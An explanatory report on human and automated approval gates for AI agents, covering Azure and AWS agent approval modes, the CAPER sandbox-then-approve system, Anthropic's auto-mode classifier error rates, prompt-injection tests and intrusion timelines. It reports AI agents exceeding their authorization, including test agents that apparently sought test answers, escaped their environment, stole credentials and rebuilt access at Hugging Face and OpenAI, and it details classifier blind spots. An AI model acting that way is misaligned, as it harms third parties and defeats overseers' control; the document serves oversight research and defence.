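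Microsoft is building a different system, in which a separate program scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions with current evidence run automatically, and the rest wait for a person to approve them. This could greatly reduce the number of requests reviewers have to answer, but it also means the scoring program can approve actions wrongly. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design.

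### Approval in Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent

The two products differ most in whether they allow changes without approval.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Runs without approval | Available by default |
| Changes | Wait in Review mode, run at once in Autonomous mode | Off by default; once enabled, each one waits for approval |
| Deletions | Blocked | Refused even if the operator approves |

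Azure SRE Agent has an agent-wide default of Review, but it is only a fallback. Customers choose a mode for each incident response plan and scheduled task, and both default to Autonomous, according to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation. In March, Microsoft still listed Review as the default for response plans. If a customer now creates a plan without changing the mode, the agent acts first and reports afterwards. Microsoft's engineers nevertheless write that every change in production currently requires approval. They may be describing how Microsoft itself runs the agent, so customers should check the mode of each plan.

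Microsoft's advice is stricter than the default. It recommends Review for security alerts as well as for production, and suggests two to four weeks in that mode before staff switch the repairs they consistently approve to Autonomous. Staff may be approving a repair consistently because it is safe or because they have stopped reading the requests, so they should also check what the repairs did. For actions outside Azure, such as sending email, Microsoft offers separate rules that allow a tool, deny it or make the agent ask first. Even an Autonomous plan can stall at night if the agent lacks a permission, because it then asks a person to lend it theirs.

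AWS gave DevOps Agent the ability to change resources on 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, and calls these changes directed actions. Takayama (2026) tested them that week in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The customer creates a role that sets the upper limit on the agent's permissions. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation on those resources. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains. In Takayama's first scenario, the agent needed to restore a firewall rule for a database. The role permitted this, but the operation was not on AWS's list, so the agent could not do it. In the second, the agent asked to add a missing network route, Takayama pressed Approve and the application recovered.

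Takayama had also told the agent to carry out the repair, so the approval confirmed that the agent had understood its instructions but was not an independent review. A company that wants an independent review needs someone other than the person who gave the instructions to approve the action.

AWS's agent would not delete `invoice-export-prod` even with approval. Besides deletions, it will not change the boundaries that limit an identity's permissions or hand a role to another service, which could indirectly widen the agent's access. AWS's ready-made policy for the agent's role also leaves out nearly all actions on identities.

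AWS's *Document history*, which runs to 11 November 2026, lists no mode for making changes without approval. The scope of an approval may be flexible, however. The sample button labels on AWS's reference page include "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader", but AWS does not explain there how much more the second covers.

### Running the command before approving it

A reviewer who reads a command has to guess what it will do. CAPER, the system that Wu and colleagues built for programming agents, runs the command first and decides afterwards. A model takes the reviewer's place. Each command goes through five steps:

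1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment that holds the agent's project.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records each request that the command makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a connection.
3. It condenses this record into a short report of changed files, credentials read, connections attempted and output. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record.
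4. The approving model reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command and gives a reason.
5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent gets the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

In one test, the agent ran a script whose name suggested it checked the project's dependencies. The script read a file of credentials and tried to connect to the internet. The command showed neither action, but the report listed both, and the model blocked it.

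Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary programming request can lead to harm, such as a leaked credential or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites another file. Each of these is paired with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent in all the tests.

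| System | Basis of the decision | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | Request, history and command | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Request and command | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Request and command | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
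| YoloFS | The agent reviews its own file changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | Rules, and a model that reads the transcript | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | Observed effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Qwen3Guard's perfect score on the twins means little, because it blocked nothing on YoloFS-Ext. YoloFS relies on the agent to undo its own damage. The agent reverted something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but it reverted nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. This is good evidence against letting an agent judge its own work.

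Some of CAPER's advantage could come from its approving model or from the software around the agent, so Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with CAPER and kept both models the same. With CAPER, 10.0% of the SABER tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% for the built-in classifier. On YoloFS-Ext, the figures were 6.9% and 62.7%. When CAPER's own approving model worked without the effects report, 17.6% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm and 61.8% of the safe twins were blocked. Adding the report reduced harm, and reduced false alarms even more. With a weaker approving model, the report led to far fewer blocked safe twins, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

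The size of CAPER's lead on SABER depends partly on the scoring. Wu and colleagues revised SABER's scoring rules after finding false positives. Under the original rules, CAPER still leads, with a rate of 9.0% against 16.0% for the best of the other six systems. Wu and colleagues ran each task once and did not test attackers who adapt to CAPER, for example with a script that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful inside it. The 1.0% for safe twins counts only blocks of the command that completes the task. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks (52.5%), so at least five safe twins had some command blocked. CAPER also substantially reduced useful work on SABER, where the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with CAPER and 57.4% without approval.

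### Calls that leave the sandbox

CAPER can undo a command because everything the command changed is inside the container. It switches the network off because restoring the container would not undo changes made elsewhere, such as deleting a role from AWS's records, sending an email or uploading a file.

With the network off, a script that deletes the role `invoice-export-prod` would fail, and the report would show an attempted connection to AWS. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records outgoing requests and answers with placeholders. The reviewer would then see the deletion request, but not what depends on the role. Placeholders can also mislead the reviewer, because a script that first requests a list of roles from AWS and gets an invented one may behave quite differently than it would in production. After approval, the real request still has to be sent, and nobody has observed its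 effects beforehand.

A dry run can fill part of this gap, but how much depends on the service. Kubernetes can process a change without saving it and return the result, so the reviewer can compare the state before and after. Many calls to EC2, AWS's server-rental service, accept a dry-run flag, but it checks only whether the caller has permission. AWS's call for deleting a role has no dry-run flag.

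The gateway has to assemble its own preview for the role by looking up when the role was last used, which servers run under it and which jobs refer to it. It needs only read-only calls to do this. AWS already runs code from its agent's investigations in a sandbox that can only read from the customer's account, and a gateway could gather its evidence the same way. The preview will still miss a program outside the account that uses the role once a year.

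Basing the preview on such records is safer than basing it on a model's forecast. When Wu and colleagues had a model predict a command's effects from the code, harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 3.9%, lower than with observation, but the approving model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. They did not test cloud calls, so it is unclear how close a preview from the provider's records would come to observing the effects.

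### What to measure

The median time to an answer can make a gate look faster than it is. In Wu and colleagues' test, the effects report barely changed the approving model's median time, which was 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it. But it cut the 95th percentile, the time that only the slowest 5% of answers exceed, from 11.4 seconds to 6.4. People's response times probably vary much more, since an engineer may be at a desk or asleep.

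Expired requests need their own count. If engineers answer 90 of 100 requests within ten minutes and let the other ten expire after an hour, a report on answered requests alone would show that nobody waited longer than ten minutes. Across all 100, the 95th percentile wait is at least an hour, and one request in ten expired. The report should also break these figures down by time of day and type of action, because the ten expired requests might all be night-time repairs, which would mean the gate works well only in office hours.

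A company should also compare the gateway's records with the cloud provider's log, because response times can't show whether a change bypassed the gate. AWS, for instance, records who approved each of its agent's changes. Any change under an agent's identity that required approval but has none on record bypassed the gate.

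## How often human and automated approvers miss dangerous actions

A gateway's log records who approved a change, but not whether that person would have noticed a dangerous one. Testing this requires showing approvers a dangerous request and recording what they do. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of this kind involving Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate model call, allows or blocks each action instead.

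### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

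The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to spot too.

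Human testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when the command appeared, and testers who click quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers blocked so few dangerous commands overall, because even early in a session they approved about five out of six.

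The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers were not working on their own systems, so an engineer guarding a live database might well do better than 13.6%. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every action would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

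### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic's usage data are consistent with people approving prompts without reviewing them carefully. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous actions, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, since it shows that users do object when they have something worth reading. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic does not say how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

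Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions ran on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, usually because they showed a command but not its effect on files. Without a classifier, then, many people would in practice have no check at all.

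Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

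Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real work, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. Users may switch to manual approval when a task is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems are more likely to flag sessions with blocked attempts, they will flag more harmless auto-mode sessions, which would lower the percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm even if the classifier prevented nothing.

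Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, the changes that approval gates in cloud systems are meant to catch.

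### How the classifier works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the classifier and reports its error rates as of March 2026. Fixed rules let some actions through without consulting it. Every other action goes through up to two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to blocking, without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
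2. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The second stage only ever reconsiders actions that the first has flagged. It can therefore remove false alarms, but it can't catch anything that the first stage missed, and it sometimes releases a dangerous action that the first stage had stopped. Anthropic's measurements show both effects:

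| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic collected the 52 examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

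In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it may treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user did not ask for. Anthropic has tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix so far has done more harm than good.

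The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Leaving these out prevents the agent from arguing for its own request and keeps an attacker's text away from the classifier. But it also means the classifier often cannot check where a target came from. If an agent asks to delete a volume the user never named, the classifier has no result from the cloud provider to show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. The PocketOS agent apparently misjudged which environment its volume belonged to, although the default rules against hunting for credentials might have stopped it earlier.

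By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases before and after the changes, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also describes an internal case that is relevant to any cloud account. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the change.

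Another test gives little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and left it almost nothing to catch. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, a rate that would produce fewer than one success in 720 attempts on average. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that the project's own instructions tell it to use.

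### Ambiguous instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently and got a far worse result. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for deploying and running software (DevOps). Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open the exact target, the blast radius or the level of risk. One such prompt might be "remove the old test servers" in an account where three groups of servers could count as old. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

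Some of these actions never reached the classifier. Among those that did, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. It blocked the other 29.7%, along with 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block gave practically no information about whether an action was dangerous.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between the 17% and 81.0% miss rates to the difference in workload. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary sessions at a software company, in which some users had presumably said exactly what they wanted, while every request in AmPermBench is deliberately ambiguous. The classifier is known to be weak at judging what the user has consented to, so it should miss many more dangerous actions on a benchmark where consent is always unclear.

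Neither figure is a forecast for a particular company. If half of the dangerous actions in its cloud account came from instructions as vague as AmPermBench's and half from ordinary ones, the miss rate would be about 49%. The rate is probably closer to 81% when engineers type hurried instructions at 03:00, and lower when they name the exact server. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it in the spring.

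### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces mostly unwarranted blocks when danger is rare. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With Anthropic's March figures, the classifier blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. It catches 83% of the 10 dangerous ones, or 8.3 on average. Of roughly 48 blocks, about one in six is warranted. The same calculation works for other error rates:

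| False alarms and misses | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Warranted blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, March: 0.4% and 17% | 40 | 8.3 | About 1 in 6 |
| First stage alone: 8.5% and 6.6% | 849 | 9.3 | About 1 in 90 |
| AmPermBench, actions judged: 31.9% and 70.3% | 3,187 | 3.0 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Adding the second stage thus avoids about 800 interruptions but misses about one more dangerous action in ten. That is reasonable for a programming agent, but it may not be for a gate in front of production databases. A company could use only the strict first stage for the few calls that can delete or expose data, and both stages for everything else.

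A precision of one in six is tolerable in auto mode because a false alarm causes little disruption. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The same precision would be much harder to accept in automatic containment, where a false alarm causes far more disruption.

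Letting the agent try again also carries a risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, quotes one who refused several requests and then saw the agent continue with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. Counting consecutive blocks helps only if someone then looks at what the agent was trying to achieve.

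### Why people approve dangerous requests

Fatigue does not explain the testers' mistakes early in their sessions, but automation bias might. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Refusing a permission prompt can also take more effort than approving it, because approval takes one keystroke, while the person refusing may have to work out what the agent should do instead.

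It is uncertain how far this applies to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did work that resembled their real jobs. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's paid testers performed worse than a company's own engineers would.

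However, engineers don't always pay attention even when the project is their own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who use agents sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were given programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a hidden defect, and sometimes code that visibly failed. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. In earlier interviews, one user recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

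A dangerous request to a gate is more like a hidden defect than a visible failure. The request to delete `invoice-export-prod` came with a true reason and a valid command, and nothing about it would have prompted a reviewer to check for a quarterly job.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows over time because overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation leaves operators with less practice and less knowledge of the situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. An engineer who has not changed a role by hand for a year may no longer think to ask which jobs run only once a quarter. Mitchell and colleagues add that quick approvals could also make the agents worse, because developers who train agents on what users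 approve may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while a plan is already running. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. This is plausible, but most of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report* cites one such study, in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of its introduction. It is unknown whether engineers who approve agents' changes lose skill at a similar rate.

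### Fewer prompts

Reducing the number of prompts, the obvious remedy for approval fatigue, does not reliably improve judgement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task. One group was asked to approve each action, a second let a model handle some of them, and a third wrote rules beforehand that allowed a type of action, forbade it or made the agent ask.

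| Design | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model handles some | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The group with the most prompts blocked the most. In the second group, seven in ten prompts concerned an excessive action, and people approved nearly half of those. The rules had little effect in the third group because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which delayed the decision until the agent was already working.

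Eighteen actions in a day are probably too few to cause fatigue, so despite Yan's results, fewer prompts could still help someone who would otherwise see hundreds. Many of the excessive actions were also mild. Almost everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, whereas about a third of the first group allowed it to delete an old timesheet permanently. Yan also extended recruitment for the third group alone, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Still, together with the 17% that Anthropic's testers managed early on, the study suggests that a rested reviewer with few prompts will miss a good deal if the prompts are uninformative.

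### Plans and better evidence

Users were more willing to reject plans, which suggests that approval works better when the reviewer can see what the agent is trying to do. But reviewers can also miss a bad step in a reasonable plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of displaying an agent's work in three studies with 12 participants each. Participants found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent had taken a reasonable approach. The final display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. It also made them more confident when they missed an error.

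There is more support for giving reviewers better evidence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer whose prompt shows only the last step has no reason to refuse.

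Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, in one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

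Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Organizing the facts appeared to help further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may be due to chance. The last two displays performed the same on malicious requests that depended on several linked steps, with reviewers approving 7 of 30 in each case. Because half of all requests were malicious, the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than an engineer who sees one bad request a year. With that caveat, the result agrees with CAPER's, where a report of observed effects made a model's approvals more accurate.

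The best argument for fewer prompts is that good evidence takes time to read. At 33 seconds each, reviewing all 10,000 actions in the earlier example would take about 92 hours, while reviewing only the 48 that the classifier blocked would take less than half an hour. A reviewer could then give each of the 48 proper attention, but would not see the 1.7 dangerous actions that the classifier missed. High-risk production changes should therefore go to a person whether or not a classifier blocks them.

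Hossain and colleagues suggest dividing the work differently. Their monitor traces which data went into which file and returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. They propose sending those cases to a person with a statement of what is missing. People could be most useful in those cases and in ones that depend on what someone consented to. The engineer who asked to have old servers removed knows which servers they meant, while the classifier can only infer it.

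### Testing the reviewers

A company can measure its own reviewers much as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally replacing a harmless request with a dangerous one that cannot run. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. If a team catches 30 out of 30 planted requests, its miss rate on requests of that kind is probably below 10%. The tests also mean that reviewers see dangerous requests more often, which gives them a reason to keep reading.

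Mitchell and colleagues warn that these tests are workplace surveillance, and that managers may turn the results into a performance score. Reviewers would then have an incentive to refuse anything unfamiliar. The company should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise pass every test.

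## Deciding which events to contain before anyone is asked

An approval gate can hold only the calls that pass through it. An intruder with a stolen credential calls the cloud provider directly, and the company finds out from its logs. On 28 November 2025, an intruder used a stolen key to gain administrator rights in one company's AWS account in about eight minutes. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstruct the attack in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, written for Sysdig, which sells software for detecting such intrusions.

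### Eight minutes in an AWS account

The victim had left an access key in public storage buckets. The key belonged to a user that probably existed to automate AI tasks, and it let the intruder read most of the account and change the code of Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on request. The intruder listed what the account held, tried several roles with promising names, and then rewrote a function that ran with administrator rights. The first version targeted a user called adminGH, who was not an administrator despite the name, and a later version created a new key for an actual administrator.

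Brucato and Clark give a total time but no times for the individual steps. In order, the steps were:

| Step | What someone could have asked a person | What the intruder already had |
|---|---|---|
| The key sits in a public bucket | May we disable this key? | Possibly nothing yet |
| The intruder lists servers, databases, secrets and AI services | Does this user normally survey the whole account? | A working key and a map of the account |
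| The intruder rewrites the function | Did anyone plan this change? | A way to run code as an administrator |
| The function creates a key for an administrator | Did anyone order this key? | Full control, with a key that does not expire |
| The intruder spreads to other identities | Which of these should we disable? | Several ways back in |

Only the first question could safely have waited for an answer. An engineer alerted when the function changed would have had a few minutes at most to wake up, log in and work out what the function did. If the engineer had replied after forty minutes, as in the earlier on-call example, the intruder would already have had administrator rights for more than half an hour.

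The intruder used 19 identities in total: five users, one of them new and with administrator rights, and 14 sessions in six roles. The intruder also copied stored secrets, logs, program code and internal files, ran AI models at the victim's expense and rented a server at $32.77 an hour. One of the intruder's scripts would have opened a server to the internet, and revoking the AWS credentials would not then have shut the intruder out of it.

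This is one case, published by a company with a commercial interest in showing that attacks are fast, so eight minutes is better read as a possible time than a typical one. Brucato and Clark point out that giving the function a role with fewer permissions would have closed this route. They also suspect that a language model wrote the code, partly because the intruder tried made-up account numbers such as 123456789012. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because AWS uses the same number in its documentation.

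### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

For a slower intrusion in July 2026, the times come from the companies involved instead of a security vendor. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. During the test, agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. The agents were apparently looking for the test's answers.

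Most of the times below (in UTC) come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The detail about administrator rights at 22:43 and the final entry come from Hugging Face's technical timeline, as summarized by the IT firm noze in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A production server discloses its own credentials to an agent |
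| 05:04 | An agent posts the credentials where other agents can read them |
| 16:07 | An agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server for the first time |
| 20:18 | Agents take a key to the company's private network |
| 22:43 | One stolen credential gives administrator rights over several clusters (groups of machines) |
| Sunday 12 July, 16:18 | Agents take database credentials, messaging tokens and dozens of keys for outside services |
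| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download source code |
| 14:14 | Last recorded action, after staff cut off network access |

Almost 58 hours passed between the first disclosure of production credentials and the last action. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It gives no hour, but staff probably noticed on the Monday. They cut off network access, revoked and replaced credentials, rebuilt the compromised servers and closed the flaws that had let the agents in. Replacing the first stolen credentials would not have ended the intrusion, because the agents could have collected new ones through the same flaw. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* says the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path.

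The damage could have been much worse. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

This intrusion was slow enough for people to respond. The intruder took about 18 hours to get from the first stolen production credentials to administrator rights, so an engineer who answered an alert within forty minutes could have started work before most of the damage was done. Hugging Face's monitoring produced warnings. According to noze, nobody had set the system to combine them and raise their priority, while Anzenna, a security vendor, writes that the system combined them correctly but never paged anyone. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that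 the weekend affected its response.

Some steps were far quicker than the campaign as a whole. Anzenna reports that an agent using a shared service identity gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second. According to Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026), spending thirty seconds reviewing each of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions would have taken 147 hours. Docker sells isolation software for agents, but its calculation is a fair argument against approving an agent's actions one at a time. A defender could still have started the response by promptly answering one alert about the stolen credentials, without judging every action.

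### An alert that took five and a half hours to act on

An incident on OpenAI's own systems is better evidence against waiting. On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, a monitoring tool warned at 12:03 that machine roles in OpenAI's research systems were making unusual identity-related calls. At 14:43, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 and deleted the account early the next morning.

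The alert came two hours and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets, but people did not stop the runs until five hours and thirty-four minutes after the alert. They had also misjudged an earlier warning on 27 June, when on-call staff traced a suspicious scan of the internal network to a test of the same kind and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

When the monitors that read its models' reasoning issue one of their most serious warnings, OpenAI now expects the staff who receive it to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds, which would give staff a limited time to veto the shutdown.

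If the 30-minute rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But staff might not have known what to pause, because they connected the alert with the tests only later. A program could have disabled the roles named in the alert without anyone making that connection. The agents might still have reached the secrets, since they were using more than one credential.

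### The argument for containing first

The Hugging Face agents shared the first production credentials 26 minutes after obtaining them. From then on, Hugging Face could not find and delete every copy, but it could revoke the credentials without knowing who held them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

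An intruder is harder to contain the longer it has to use its permissions to gain more. At Hugging Face, the agents used their control of one server to get the cluster's stored secrets, including the key to the private network. With that key, they connected an outside machine to the network and reached source code that had been protected from them. By the end, cutting off one identity would have achieved little. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an initial post-mortem of the incident, says in an article for the training organization SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because staff could not tell leftover test code from real malicious software.

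The signals for these two kinds of event can also be unusually specific. A company can check whether a server's credential has been used on another machine, without having to work out who sent it and why, as it would for a suspicious database query. Such a signal is also harder to trigger falsely on purpose. An outsider who wants to cause an outage might imitate suspicious queries, but would have to steal a server's credential to use it from elsewhere, and the company should disable a stolen credential anyway. These rules suit machine identities better than human ones, because people log in from different places and devices and servers do not.

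Finally, staff can usually restore a single identity if the program was wrong. But at Hugging Face, the agents also obtained a signing key, which the company's systems used to sign identity tokens. According to noze, the agents could then make valid tokens themselves. Revoking the stolen tokens would not have helped, and replacing the key would have invalidated every token signed with it, including those used by legitimate programs. Like revoking a shared role, replacing the key should wait for a person's approval unless the company has pre-authorized it.

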